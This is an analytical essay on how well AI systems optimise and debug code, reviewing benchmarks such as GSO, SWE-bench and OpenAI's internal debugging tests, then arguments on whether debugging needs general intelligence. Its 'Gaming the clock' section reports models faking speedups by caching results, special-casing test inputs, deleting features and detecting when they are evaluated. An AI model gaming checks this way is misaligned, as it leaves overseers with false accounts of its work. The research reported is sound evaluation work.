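The table shows eight models' scores on both benchmarks, using results public by the end of April 2026. The last column is the score on the median SWE-fficiency task, where 1 matches the expert.

| Model | GSO tasks passed | SWE-fficiency, official | SWE-fficiency, median task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% | 0.155 | 1.006 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 0.148 | 1.004 |
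| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% | 0.225 | 0.986 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6% | 0.102 | 0.993 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.7% | 0.116 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 0.106 | 0.919 |
| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 0.157 | 0.950 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9% | 0.031 | 0.497 |

By spring 2026, the best models were about level with experts on a typical SWE-fficiency task but still failed badly on a few. A company that reviews every patch can discard the bad ones, but one that lets an agent change a live system unsupervised should probably care more about the ten worst results than about the average.

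Chen and colleagues also pooled ten sets of results on the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks whose expert changes had held up on every server. At least one model matched or beat the expert on 384 of these tasks, and at least one made the program faster on 449. Choosing the best of ten attempts with hindsight overstates what any one agent can do, but the results do show that few of the tasks are out of reach.

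### Where the agents fall short

Ma and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to agents working in the wrong place. More than 68% of the experts' gains came from functions that the agents never edited. In one task, the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed a function deep in the chain of calls, while the expert got most of the improvement by changing one nearer the top. An agent could make the same mistake with the library's nightly program, because the profile points to the comparison of card numbers but the waste is in the code above it. Still, editing a different function than the expert did isn't always a mistake, because there can be several ways to speed up the same program.

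Agents also tended to add shortcuts where experts removed unnecessary work. In one task, pandas, a Python library for tables of data, was converting results into a slow general-purpose format. The expert avoided the conversion and made the script 20.5 times faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a fast route for columns with no missing values, which made it 2.3 times faster. When agents fell short of the expert, they had usually stopped after 30 to 50 actions, although they were allowed 100. By Amdahl's law, the parts of a program left unimproved limit its overall speedup, so an agent that stops after the first improvement may miss a larger one.

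*PerfAgent* (2026) similarly reports that agents make poor use of profilers and so miss bottlenecks that span layers of software or lie inside the compiled parts of a Python library. *FormulaCode* (2026), a benchmark based on 957 real bottlenecks, also found that agents were better at speeding up single functions than whole projects.

But some of the shortfall has little to do with diagnosis. Shetty and colleagues gave o4-mini a written plan of the expert's change, including which files to edit. The plan covered the exploration and most of the reasoning, yet the model still passed only 5.7% of tasks in a single attempt. With ten attempts and no plan, it passed 21.4% of the tasks that needed only Python and 4.0% of the others. For that model, at least, writing fast low-level code was itself a large obstacle.

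Chen and colleagues' work on newer models supports the same conclusion. They looked at the 66 tasks where none of the ten sets of results reached the expert's speed, and compared the best attempt at each with the expert's change. In 32 cases the agent had used the same broad kind of optimisation but its code was still slower, often because it hadn't applied the idea widely or carefully enough. Picking the best of ten attempts removes most of those in which the agent looked in the wrong place, so this finding contradicts Ma and colleagues less than it seems to.

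Ma and colleagues also ran a small test of whether a model can choose what to measure. They showed Gemini 2.5 Flash the expert's change and the relevant files, and asked it to write a script that the change would speed up. The change made no significant difference to 47% of the model's scripts. The comparison with people is unfair, because the researchers had kept only tasks where their own scripts worked, and the model was small even by 2025 standards. But a model that can't write a script to show a known speedup would struggle to choose Newman's hinge points.

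### Gaming the clock

A program's running time is easy to improve dishonestly. If a test requests the same bill from the library's program five times, a patch can make the program calculate the bill once, store the answer and return it for the other four requests. The test will run much faster, but the library's readers won't notice any speedup.

Shetty and Jain (2025) checked how often models tried to game the GSO benchmark. They gave GPT-5 each patch along with the tests, the expert's version and a list of criteria, asked several times whether the patch was a genuine improvement, and took the majority verdict. On average, models tried to game the benchmark in 30% of attempts, and in 18% they did so and still passed the correctness tests. Some patches stored earlier results, some worked only for the test's own inputs, and some deleted features. The verdicts come from another language model,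 though Shetty and Jain adjusted the method after checking hundreds of cases by hand. GSO also requires patches to reach 95% of the expert's speed, which screens out many of the cruder tricks, so the effect on its scores is smaller than these rates suggest.

Ma and colleagues saw some agents inspect the call stack to find out whether the evaluation was running their code, and others save results from one timing run to use in the next. They changed the benchmark to reject both. *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui and Ma, 2026) tested seven combinations of model and agent program on 12 long tasks that include profiling and diagnosis. Some of the largest speedups came from shortcuts specific to the benchmark, so Cui and Ma conclude that raw speedup isn't a safe score.

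A patch that fools the clock is a kind of symptom patch, since it improves the measurement and leaves the users waiting.

### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a task that the company runs on each of its new models. Claude receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to cut its running time as far as it can. The faster version must pass the same tests of correctness as the original. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52× in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

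Anthropic reports these results about its own product, and warns in a footnote against reading the 52 as a speedup of real training, because the figure depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. By Amdahl's law, a program can become 52 times faster only if the parts Claude left alone took at most 1/52 of the original running time, or about 2%. Few programs that engineers have already tuned leave that much room. The comparison between models is sounder because they all started from the same code, and a rise from 3 to 52 in under a year is hard to dismiss.

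Anthropic's result also seems at odds with GSO, where the best models still miss the target on more than half of the tasks. Part of the reason is probably that GSO's target is a change a specialist made to a widely used library, while Anthropic's starting point is code that left a lot of room for improvement. The training code is also small enough to understand as a whole, while a GSO task can involve several languages and layers of software.

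### Making code faster and explaining why it slowed down

Both jobs involve running the program, timing it and reading the code, so skill at one should help with the other. They differ in what the system receives and what counts as success.

The GSO prompt, which Epoch AI's *GSO* reproduces, gives the agent a slow script and instructions to time it, edit the project, and time it again to confirm the improvement. The agent doesn't have to find out which of many operations is slow, or under what conditions. Chen and colleagues make this criticism of all three benchmarks they audited. They point out that in production, engineers start from profiles, traces and dashboards, decide which operation is worth changing, and have no ready-made test that immediately shows whether they were right.

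Whoever writes a script that reproduces a slowdown may already have solved most of the problem, as Newman's slow search index shows. Roughly one file in a million caused the trouble. If his team had built a test from 10,000 files chosen at random, there would have been about a 1% chance that it contained even one of the files responsible. An agent could have made that test run ten times faster without fixing the problem.

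A clear score also lets trial and error partly replace understanding. An agent that can time its code in a minute can try a hundred edits and keep the fastest without knowing why it is faster. Someone explaining a slowdown has no such score, and can test the explanation only by predicting something else that should be true or by releasing a fix and waiting. Anthropic draws a related distinction between the training-code task, which it describes as work towards a goal that someone else has set, and the more open-ended work that engineers receive as they gain experience. Its example of the open-ended kind is "Investigate why the network slows down under heavy load".

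On the other hand, a good enough optimiser may not need the explanation. The library's server was slow because an address lookup had added half a millisecond to each request. Saving half a millisecond anywhere in the code that every request uses would bring the delay back to 100 milliseconds. A machine that could reliably find such savings would end many slowdowns without diagnosing them. This would fail when the cause keeps growing, as a table might, because the delay would return. It would also fail when the waste is many times larger than any saving elsewhere, as it probably was with Newman's index.

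The rise in optimisation scores is good evidence that models can now read performance-critical code, experiment on it and improve it, often as well as an expert. It is much weaker evidence that they can explain an unexpected slowdown in a live system, and there is little direct evidence on that question. DISTDEBUG-BENCH has very few performance bugs, and Pinto's case of slow marketing messages is a single incident, in which the agent lacked live figures.

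A direct test would start from a slowdown that engineers have already explained. The agent would get the dashboards, the code and its history, and permission to add a limited amount of logging, but no script that reproduces the slowdown. It would have to name the cause and predict a measurement it had not seen. OpenAI's questions about delays in its own engineering work are closer to this test than the optimisation benchmarks are, because the agent must explain the delay rather than produce a faster program.

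## How well AI systems fix bugs in whole projects and at work

OpenAI draws those questions from its own delayed projects and keeps them private. Most claims about how well AI can debug rest instead on SWE-bench, a public test that uses issues from real projects. In early 2026, the best models passed about 80% of the tasks in the main version of SWE-bench but answered fewer than 10% of OpenAI's questions correctly.

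### How a bug report becomes a score

Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench in October 2023. They took its tasks from 12 Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Each task pairs an issue posted there, which may report a bug or ask for a new feature, with the change that resolved it. Programmers usually submit new tests with such a change.

In one issue, Django, the Python framework for websites, accepted usernames that ended in a line break. Django checks each username against a pattern of permitted characters, and the pattern ended in a dollar sign. Programmers use the dollar sign to mean that the text must end there, but in Python it also matches just before a final line break. The fix replaced the dollar sign with a stricter end marker in two places.

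To make this into a task, the evaluators restore Django's code to the version before the fix. They give the model that code and the text of the issue, but not the programmer's fix or the tests, and the model has to edit the code to resolve the issue. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each task has two sets of tests. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the issue is properly resolved. Here, such a test might check that Django rejects a username with a line break. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the fix, so they catch repairs that break something else. The model passes the task only if every test passes, and it is not asked to explain what caused the bug.

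### From 2% to 81%

The best model in the original study, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of 2,294 tasks, or about 45 of them. A retrieval program chose some files, and the model wrote its whole change in one go, without being able to search the project or run anything.

Some of the tasks were also unfair. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three people checking each one, and kept 500 that seemed sound as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 scored 74.9% on it in August 2025, and about six months later the record was 80.9%. The rise from 1.96% therefore reflects fairer tasks and better tools as well as better models. Differences of a point or two between recent scores mean little, partly because evaluators don't all use the same tasks. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500, while the results in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* come from 484.

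When progress slowed, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One issue was a request for Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to show type information in its diagrams. The programmer who added this wrote a function called "get_annotation", and the tests load it by name, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests covered work that the description left out. One change to SymPy, a mathematics library, had resolved three issues, but the task describes only one of them and the tests check all three. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous problems.

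Models pass some of the 82 flawed tasks. If they couldn't, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, close to the record of 80.9%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which would add about six points to its score. In one, the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning included the parameter's name and the fact that Django had probably introduced it around version 4.1, which the model had presumably learned in training.

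OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, across 15 exchanges, to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce parts of some descriptions or fixes. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix for the username task, including the line numbers, when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that its questions hadn't given too much away.

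OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. Epoch AI also rates the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It is a harder set of tasks from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. The same questioning had shown that models had memorised some details of these tasks too, but fewer, and no model reproduced a complete fix. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Reviewers then judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken. If those tasks rejected every correct solution, a model that followed only the task descriptions couldn't score much above 70%. A score of 80.3% therefore suggests that some of the broken tasks accept faulty solutions, or that the models had memorised or guessed requirements missing from the descriptions.

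### What passing a task shows about diagnosis

OpenAI's audit quotes four task descriptions, and three of them name the function or class that needs changing. The SymPy issue names the function, gives an input that makes it go wrong, and points out the condition it doesn't check. Another is headed "ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None", which identifies the function, the unwanted behaviour and when it happens. If Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the username issue correctly, that issue also included the new pattern. The fourth description, the request about Pylint's diagrams, isn't obviously about a defect.

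OpenAI chose these examples to illustrate flawed tests and memorised answers, so they aren't a representative sample. But many people who report issues in programming tools are programmers, and those who have worked out the cause tend to mention it. A model that receives such a report still has to write the change without breaking anything else, but the reporter has already done the exploration and most of the reasoning.

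The reports in Jiang and colleagues' distributed-system benchmark were usually less helpful, and GPT-6 Astra found far fewer root causes when the report didn't name the faulty code. Researchers could make a similar comparison on SWE-bench by removing function names and suggested fixes from the issues, running the same models again, and measuring how far the scores fell. The drop would be a rough estimate of how much of the diagnosis came from the people who wrote the reports. The estimate would be too low if the models still recognised the tasks.

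Failing a task doesn't prove that a model misdiagnosed the problem, either. A model could understand exactly what Pylint lacked and still fail because it chose a different name for a function. High scores on SWE-bench are good evidence that models can make a described change in a real project, but scores, whether high or low, are much weaker evidence of how well models diagnose problems.

### OpenAI's unexplained delays

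OpenAI-Proof Q&A tests diagnosis much more directly. OpenAI described it in the system card for GPT-5, a document about the model's abilities and risks. Its 20 problems each delayed a major project at OpenAI by at least a day, and some affected the outcome of large training runs or product launches. They are "OpenAI-proof" because each took a team at the company more than a day to solve. The model receives the code and the files left over from the original work, such as logs and experimental data, and has to explain the root cause.

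OpenAI's examples are unexpected "performance regressions", strange measurements during training and subtle programming errors. A performance regression may be a program that has become slower, which would make this a test of the narrow version of the claim. But in machine learning, "performance" often means how well a model does its job, so OpenAI may have meant models that had become less accurate. The broad version of the claim covers both slower programs and less accurate models.

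OpenAI has since replaced the test with a larger one, also based on its own bugs.

| Published | Test | Problems | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI-Proof Q&A | 20 | GPT-5 | 2% |
| March 2026 | OpenAI-Proof Q&A | 20 | GPT-5.2-Codex | 8.33% |
| September 2026 | Internal Research Debugging Evaluation | 41 | GPT-6 Astra | 78.05% |

The 8.33% was the best result in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), so the newer model the card describes did no better. A single attempt at each of the 20 problems could only produce a multiple of 5%, so the first two scores must be averages over repeated attempts. For example, five correct explanations in 60 attempts would give 8.33%.

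OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that some of the 20 problems were impossible to solve under the test's conditions. Perhaps the saved files lacked a measurement that the original team could make. The early scores therefore understate what the models could do, though the models probably still failed most of the solvable problems. Even if half of the problems were impossible, GPT-5.2-Codex would have solved only about 17% of the rest.

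The replacement uses real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which took experienced researchers a few hours to a few days to fix. It also includes six tasks in which the model must rediscover misbehaviour by an AI system, or a faulty training environment, without being told what to look for. GPT-6 Astra's score of 78.05% is consistent with 32 successes out of 41. With so few bugs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 88%.

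The 8% and 78% in the table come from different tests. Some of the new bugs took only hours to resolve, and OpenAI chose them after learning that some of the old problems were impossible. The models also improved between the two tests. The news site The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, scored 16 points higher than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's newer set of research tests, which covers debugging along with other work. We can't tell how much of the difference in the table comes from better models and how much from easier problems without running GPT-6 Astra on the solvable part of the old test.

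Even so, these two tests are probably the closest anyone has come to testing the broad version of the claim. The bugs are real, they delayed skilled people, and they come from a private codebase, so models are less likely to have memorised the answers than with SWE-bench. OpenAI expects debugging to be an early sign of wider research ability, partly because many of the bugs require searching through a lot of information without building anything new. GPT-6 Astra scores below the level that OpenAI takes as a sign of "High" capability in AI self-improvement, which OpenAI defines as equivalent to a good mid-career research engineer.

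The tests have limits that bear on premise 1. A model working from saved files can't repeat a large training run to see what changes, so in the original test, much of its exploration had to be searching evidence that someone else had already collected. Also, because the problems are private, outsiders can't check the scores OpenAI reports.

### Bugs that nobody has reported

The same system card also has evidence about finding bugs with no failure to start from, a kind of exploration that these tests mostly leave out. In one evaluation, GPT-6 Astra searched an operating system with extra protections switched on. Within 12 hours it had found several previously unknown security holes and used one to gain privileges it wasn't supposed to have. Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of AI systems, gave it 226 challenges in finding and exploiting weaknesses in real software and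 hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had no success against fully hardened targets.

To exploit a security hole, the model has to understand how a defect corrupts the program's state and how an attacker can use that state. An engineer follows the same chain of cause and effect when debugging. Because operating systems are also large and complicated, the results are good evidence that a model can combine exploration, reasoning and code analysis on a difficult program.

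But security research avoids two of the hardest parts of debugging. Researchers don't need to know much about a program's purpose, because a stranger gaining control of the computer is a security failure whatever the program is for. Researchers looking for any vulnerability in an operating system can also abandon a difficult lead and try elsewhere, while an engineer whose customers are complaining about a particular failure has to explain that one.

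### Writing programs and debugging them

Brian Kernighan, who co-wrote the best-known book on the C programming language, remarked in the 1970s that debugging a program is twice as hard as writing it, so anyone who writes the cleverest code they can isn't clever enough to debug it. He meant this as advice to write simply, and "twice" wasn't a measurement. If something like this holds for AI systems, they should be able to write programs long before they can debug them.

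Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-AGI*, tested how well agents build software from scratch. Each of the 22 tasks requires a complete system that follows a published standard, such as a program to read web pages or to check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. The researchers estimate that each task would take an experienced developer weeks or months. Agents had to use MoonBit, a new programming language, so they were unlikely to remember a finished solution. They could see 10% of the tests and could submit their work repeatedly to learn whether it passed the rest.

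| Model | Easy (6 tasks) | Medium (8) | Hard (8) | All (22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 6 | 8 | 5 | 19 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

GPT-5.3-Codex built 19 of the 22 systems and took an average of 1.7 hours on the hard tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex, which explained about 8% of OpenAI's delays, built 17. OpenAI's own tests show a similar contrast. In one of them, Monorepo-Bench, a model has to make a change in a large internal codebase from a written description. By the time OpenAI replaced that test, models were doing so well that it was becoming less useful.

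These results show that writing a well-specified program is easier for these models than explaining a hard bug. They don't show that debugging is harder than writing code in general, as Kernighan claimed, because the two sets of tasks aren't comparable. The standards in SWE-AGI specify what each system should do, often in great detail, while the problems in OpenAI's set had already held up a team for a day. Building tasks that had also held up a team for a day would presumably be harder than those in SWE-AGI.

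In SWE-AGI, the agents that failed had often built most of the system but couldn't find the last bugs. GPT-5.3-Codex's program for logical conditions failed only 17 of 4,312 tests. GPT-5.2-Codex worked on a system for reading JavaScript for 42 hours and wrote more than 33,000 lines, but the final copy the researchers took still failed 14 of 618 tests. Zhang and colleagues observe that failed submissions often have the main parts in place but mishandle a few rare cases in the standard. Others are too slow in ways that only the hidden tests expose. The agents had evidence that something was wrong but usually couldn't see a failing case, which would make the bugs hard for a person to find too.

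Zhang and colleagues also sorted the agents' actions into categories. On hard tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex spent 41% of its actions reading code, 21% writing it and 20% debugging, while GPT-5.2-Codex spent 65%, 21% and 9%. The researchers conclude that reading is the main bottleneck, and they associate the newer model's faster progress with its larger share of debugging. But the newer model took far fewer actions per task (301 compared with 1,676), so it debugged less in absolute terms, with roughly 60 debugging actions per task compared with 150 for the older model. The categories also overlap, because every test run counts as debugging, even if it passes, and code that an agent reads to explain a failure can count as reading.

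These results are relevant to the assumption behind premise 4 that nobody can automate engineering and skip the debugging. An agent that can rebuild a faulty component in two hours may not need to understand what was wrong with it. But the new component will have its own rare failures, and the agent in SWE-AGI could check its work against a precise standard, which the library's program for fines and most of the programs that companies use don't have.

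### Developers working with AI

Tests like these leave out the people who work alongside an AI system. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do, ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks, including bug fixes, in projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developers could use AI tools. They took 19% longer when AI tools were allowed. They had expected the tools to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

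The trial didn't measure debugging separately, and its models, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. AI also had little room to help, because the developers had worked on their projects for years and already knew how the code was meant to behave, which is much of what someone debugging has to find out. The gap between what the developers believed and what happened is the result that has held up best, and it is a reason to be careful with people's reports that AI has made their debugging faster.

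METR's follow-up, which began later in 2025, suggests that the slowdown has disappeared. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. METR doubted these figures because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI and held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for. This probably made the tools look less useful than they were.

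In July 2026, Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, described porting 535,496 lines of its code in 11 days with the help of AI. Just reading that much code in 11 days, at one line a second, would take a person more than 13 hours a day.

Porting suits automation well because the old program shows what the new one should do with any input. An agent can run both and compare the results. Where they differ, the old program's result is the correct one, so the agent doesn't need the judgement that made the library's fine hard to check. People still found bugs in Bun after the port. Comparison can catch only the differences that someone thinks to test, and a bug that depends on timing may not show up in a given run. When such a bug does appear, whoever investigates it may be the first person to read that part of the code. Kernighan warned about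 code too clever for its author to debug, but code that no person wrote or read could be just as hard to debug.

OpenAI's figures suggest that people also remain involved during long tasks. In September 2026, the company reported that more than half of successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed human intervention. This counts only successes, so if agents had succeeded at 80% of such tasks, for instance, they would have completed fewer than 40% of them unaided. An intervention could be a correction to a wrong diagnosis, a decision about priorities or permission to use a system, so the figure doesn't show how often the agents got stuck on a bug.

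There is less evidence about live incidents. The distributed-system benchmarks use bugs that engineers have already explained, and Pinto himself judged the agent's mistakes in his eight incidents. A more convincing study would record the agent's diagnosis before the engineers reached their own, and have people who weren't involved compare the two once the cause was known.

Such a study should also count the time wasted on wrong diagnoses. Suppose a correct diagnosis saves an engineer 60 minutes, and a wrong one wastes 40 minutes because she follows a false lead. An agent that is right 70% of the time then saves her an average of 30 minutes per incident, while one that is right 40% of the time saves her nothing on average, since the gains and losses are both 24 minutes. If she could recognize a wrong diagnosis within five minutes, the less accurate agent would save her an average of 21 minutes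 per incident. An agent that is often wrong can therefore be useful at work as long as someone can quickly check its diagnoses.

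## Whether debugging well requires general intelligence

GPT-6 Astra solved about 78% of OpenAI's research bugs, yet it scored below the level that OpenAI associates with a good mid-career research engineer. A system can apparently be good at explaining hard bugs but fall short in other parts of the same job. This is hard to reconcile with Premise 3, which holds that a system combining exploration, reasoning and code analysis is close to generally intelligent, and so should also manage most other intellectual work that people do.

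The most rigorous defence of the premise would be a proof like the ones mathematicians use to show that a problem is NP-complete. A simple proof of this kind exists, but it proves much less than it seems to.

### Turning any question into a bug

In the 2012 paper *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, Yampolskiy models his definition of AI-completeness on NP-completeness. He imagines a "Human Oracle", a function that takes in a text and can do anything with it that any human mind could. An AI problem is one that the oracle can solve, and it is AI-complete if a computer can quickly translate every other AI problem into it.

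His first example is the Turing test, in which a machine has to answer a judge's questions as a person would. The oracle passes by definition, which meets the first condition. The test also meets the second, because the judge can ask about any problem that people can solve. A machine that always passed would therefore be able to solve every AI problem.

The same trick works for debugging if a specification can require anything. Suppose a tenant who wants legal advice writes this program and reports a bug in it.

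```
def advise():
    # Should return sound advice on whether a tenant
    # may stop paying rent while the heating is broken.
    return ""
```

Suppose a program returns an empty text, but its specification says it should return sound advice. To fix the bug, someone has to replace the empty text with that advice. A computer can instantly turn any other question into a bug of the same form. A system that could fix every bug people can fix could therefore answer every question people can answer. By Yampolskiy's definition, fixing those bugs is AI-complete.

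Debugging without any limits fails the first condition, because nobody can fix some bugs. Yampolskiy reaches the same conclusion about programming. A perfect programmer could pass the Turing test by writing, for each of the judge's remarks, a program that replies as an average person would. But programming also includes assignments such as "Write a program to pass Turing Test", which nobody then knew how to do. He therefore classes programming as AI-hard, or at least as hard as an AI-complete problem, whether or not people can do it. Unlimited debugging is AI-hard for the same reason.

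### Why the proof says little about ordinary bugs

The tenant's bug involves hardly any debugging. All the difficulty is in the comment, and nobody has to run the program, trace a value or read more than a few lines. By the same argument, almost any job becomes AI-complete once its instructions can contain any request. Proofreading would be AI-complete if proofreaders had to correct false statements, because someone could give them the sentence "The right advice for this tenant is seven" to correct.

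The proof also covers every bug that the definition allows, and the hardest of these may not resemble the bugs engineers meet. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, makes this objection to a claimed proof that learning human-like intelligence from data would take an impossible amount of computation. That proof allowed the data to follow any pattern that a computer can quickly generate, but human behaviour is much more orderly. Guerzhoy points out that the same reasoning would show that computers can't learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although they already do this well.

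He compares the error to assuming that a particular satisfiability problem must be hard because satisfiability in general is NP-complete. In a satisfiability problem, a computer gets a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false, and has to find values that meet every condition. No known method is fast on every list, but the problem is easy if each condition mentions only two variables. Given the condition "A or B", for example, making A false forces B to be true, which may force a third variable, and the computer can follow the chain.

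Many kinds of debugging are similarly restricted. Yampolskiy says that chess isn't AI-complete because a chessboard holds too little information to encode an arbitrary question. A bug report can hold far more, but the tenant's trick also depends on a specification that can include any requirement. If the specification is only that a program mustn't crash, she has no obvious way to get her advice by asking someone to stop the crash. The proof therefore suggests that if real debugging needs general intelligence, the most likely reason is what programs are supposed to do rather than the difficulty of following their code.

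### Bugs that defeat people too

Undecidability doesn't seem to give premise 3 a better foundation, because people don't seem to have any special ability to overcome it. Rice's theorem rules out any procedure that can always tell whether a program behaves as it should, and people have no way around the theorem either. For example, a short program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop only if it finds one that isn't the sum of two prime numbers. Christian Goldbach raised the question of whether such a number exists in 1742, and for more than 250 years afterwards nobody, including an engineer investigating a report that the program "hangs", could have said whether it would ever stop.

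*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) raises a similar problem for the idea of general intelligence. No system can solve every problem, because some problems are undecidable, so a generally intelligent system can only be required to solve the problems in some limited set, and whether a system qualifies depends on which set is chosen. People aren't general in the strict sense either, since they fail at long arithmetic and do best on the kinds of task that their surroundings and culture have prepared them for. Premise 3 is therefore vague until someone lists the other work that a good debugger should be able to do. Majumdar's results are purely theoretical, and a forecaster can use a rough list, such as the tasks that make up most office jobs, as long as the list stays the same before and after the system learns to debug.

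In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988), Cherniak argues that nobody could fully debug a program that models an entire human mind. He estimates that an adult might have 100,000 words and concepts, 100,000 general facts, 100,000 items in a structure of goals, two million memories of particular events, and about 600,000 patterns for seeing, hearing and moving. That comes to roughly three million items, many of them large. He estimates that the whole program would be at least 100 times the size of the software then planned for America's missile defences, which some computer scientists already thought too big to trust.

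The items would also affect one another. Cherniak imagines checking a set of beliefs for contradictions by going through every combination of true and false values. Each extra belief doubles the number of combinations. With 138 independent beliefs, a computer that checked one combination in the time light takes to cross a proton would still not have finished if it had started at the Big Bang. A mind must therefore rely on shortcuts that are sometimes wrong.

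A wrong answer could therefore be a defect or a side effect of a useful shortcut. To tell which, someone debugging the program would have to know which situations matter and how often a mistake is acceptable in each. Cherniak thinks this depends on so many human goals and needs that nobody could specify it clearly. He also expects the program to be a patchwork of special-purpose methods, so checking one part would reveal little about the others. He cites studies in which even properly tested software had about one bug in every 100 statements. At that rate, the mind's program would contain ten million bugs if it had ten million items of 100 statements each, the larger size he considers.

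Cherniak doesn't claim to have proved such a program impossible. His argument covers only programs with the unwieldy structure of a mind, and he allows that a simpler program might behave just as intelligently. Some of his evidence is also out of date. He quotes a report that programs with full proofs of correctness were all well under 500 lines long, and the CompCert compiler has since far exceeded that length. But a compiler has a precise specification, which he thinks the mind's program would lack.

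If he is roughly right, some debugging is too hard for people, who are the standard example of general intelligence. Premise 3 must therefore be about the bugs that good engineers do fix, not every possible bug. Those may be much easier to fix than bugs in general, just as satisfiability is much easier to solve when each condition has only two variables.

### An expert in every field

The best case for premise 3 begins with what programs are for. In *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, Rich and Waters (1992) restate an argument they first published in 1988. They argue that a short description of a program makes sense only to someone who already knows the field, so a machine that knows only about programming could not write the program from a customer's few lines. When a company needs a new accounting system, for example, a manager makes a vague request. An accountant turns it into detailed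 requirements, an analyst who understands both accounting and software turns those into a specification, and a programmer writes the code.

A machine that did all of this for any customer would have to be an expert in every field. Rich and Waters saw no sign that AI was anywhere near "this kind of superhuman performance". *Automated Software Engineering Myth*, a page from an Aalto University programming course, summarizes the 1988 article and adds that the machine would need expertise even in fields that nobody has invented yet.

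They also argue that requirements are never complete. A customer might say that a cash machine should take a card, ask for a password and an account, and pay out the money. This description doesn't specify how each screen should look, how the bank protects its list of passwords from its own staff, how quickly the machine must respond, or what happens if the connection fails halfway through. No customer lists all of this, so she relies on the programmer to fill the gaps sensibly and in good faith.

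Rich and Waters were discussing how programs are written, but the same gaps cause trouble in debugging. Suppose the library's annual accounts show £5,000 of income from fines, although readers have paid only £4,200. The accounts are right if the library counts a fine as income when it sends the bill, but there is a bug if it counts the fine when the reader pays. An engineer can't tell from the code which rule the library follows, and one who has never heard of the distinction might break a correct program by trying to fix it. The next complaint might be about copyright in electronic books, or about the alphabetical order of Icelandic readers, whom directories in Iceland list by first name.

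New bugs also tend to be unfamiliar. When programmers understand a bug, they write a test for it, and if it is a common kind, somebody adds a check to a compiler or an analysis tool. The bugs that reach an engineer are the ones these checks missed. Newman's slow search index was one of them, since no tool checked for a few hundred heavily shared files. If this continues, the bugs left for people will always be a little beyond what machines can already do. Keeping up with these bugs might require general intelligence, because it includes the ability to handle unfamiliar tasks.

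This argument is serious, but its first half overstates what debugging requires. Engineers debug software without being experts in every field. Someone debugging an accounting system can ask an accountant, as long as she learns enough to ask the right question and follow the answer. This takes much less than universal expertise, although a system that could do it in every field would have a good part of what people mean by general intelligence.

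Broad knowledge has also proved easier for machines to acquire than Rich and Waters expected. In 1992 they thought that conversation in ordinary language was far beyond AI, but language models now converse easily about accounting, copyright and Icelandic names. The models often lack local knowledge, such as which accounting rule a particular library follows, but a generally intelligent system wouldn't know that either until somebody told it.

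A new bug can still be of a familiar kind. The address form that erased a reader's old address before checking the new one would surprise the library's staff, but experienced programmers have seen many programs that delete old data too early. How much this experience helps depends on how many new bugs are variations on old ones.

### Vision and language

People have made arguments like premise 3 before. Yampolskiy quotes the 1991 edition of the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, which gives two examples of AI-complete problems: building a system that can see as well as a person, and building one that can understand and speak a language as well as a person. According to the entry, these might look like separate, self-contained problems, but every attempt to solve them had failed because of the context and "intelligence" they seemed to need.

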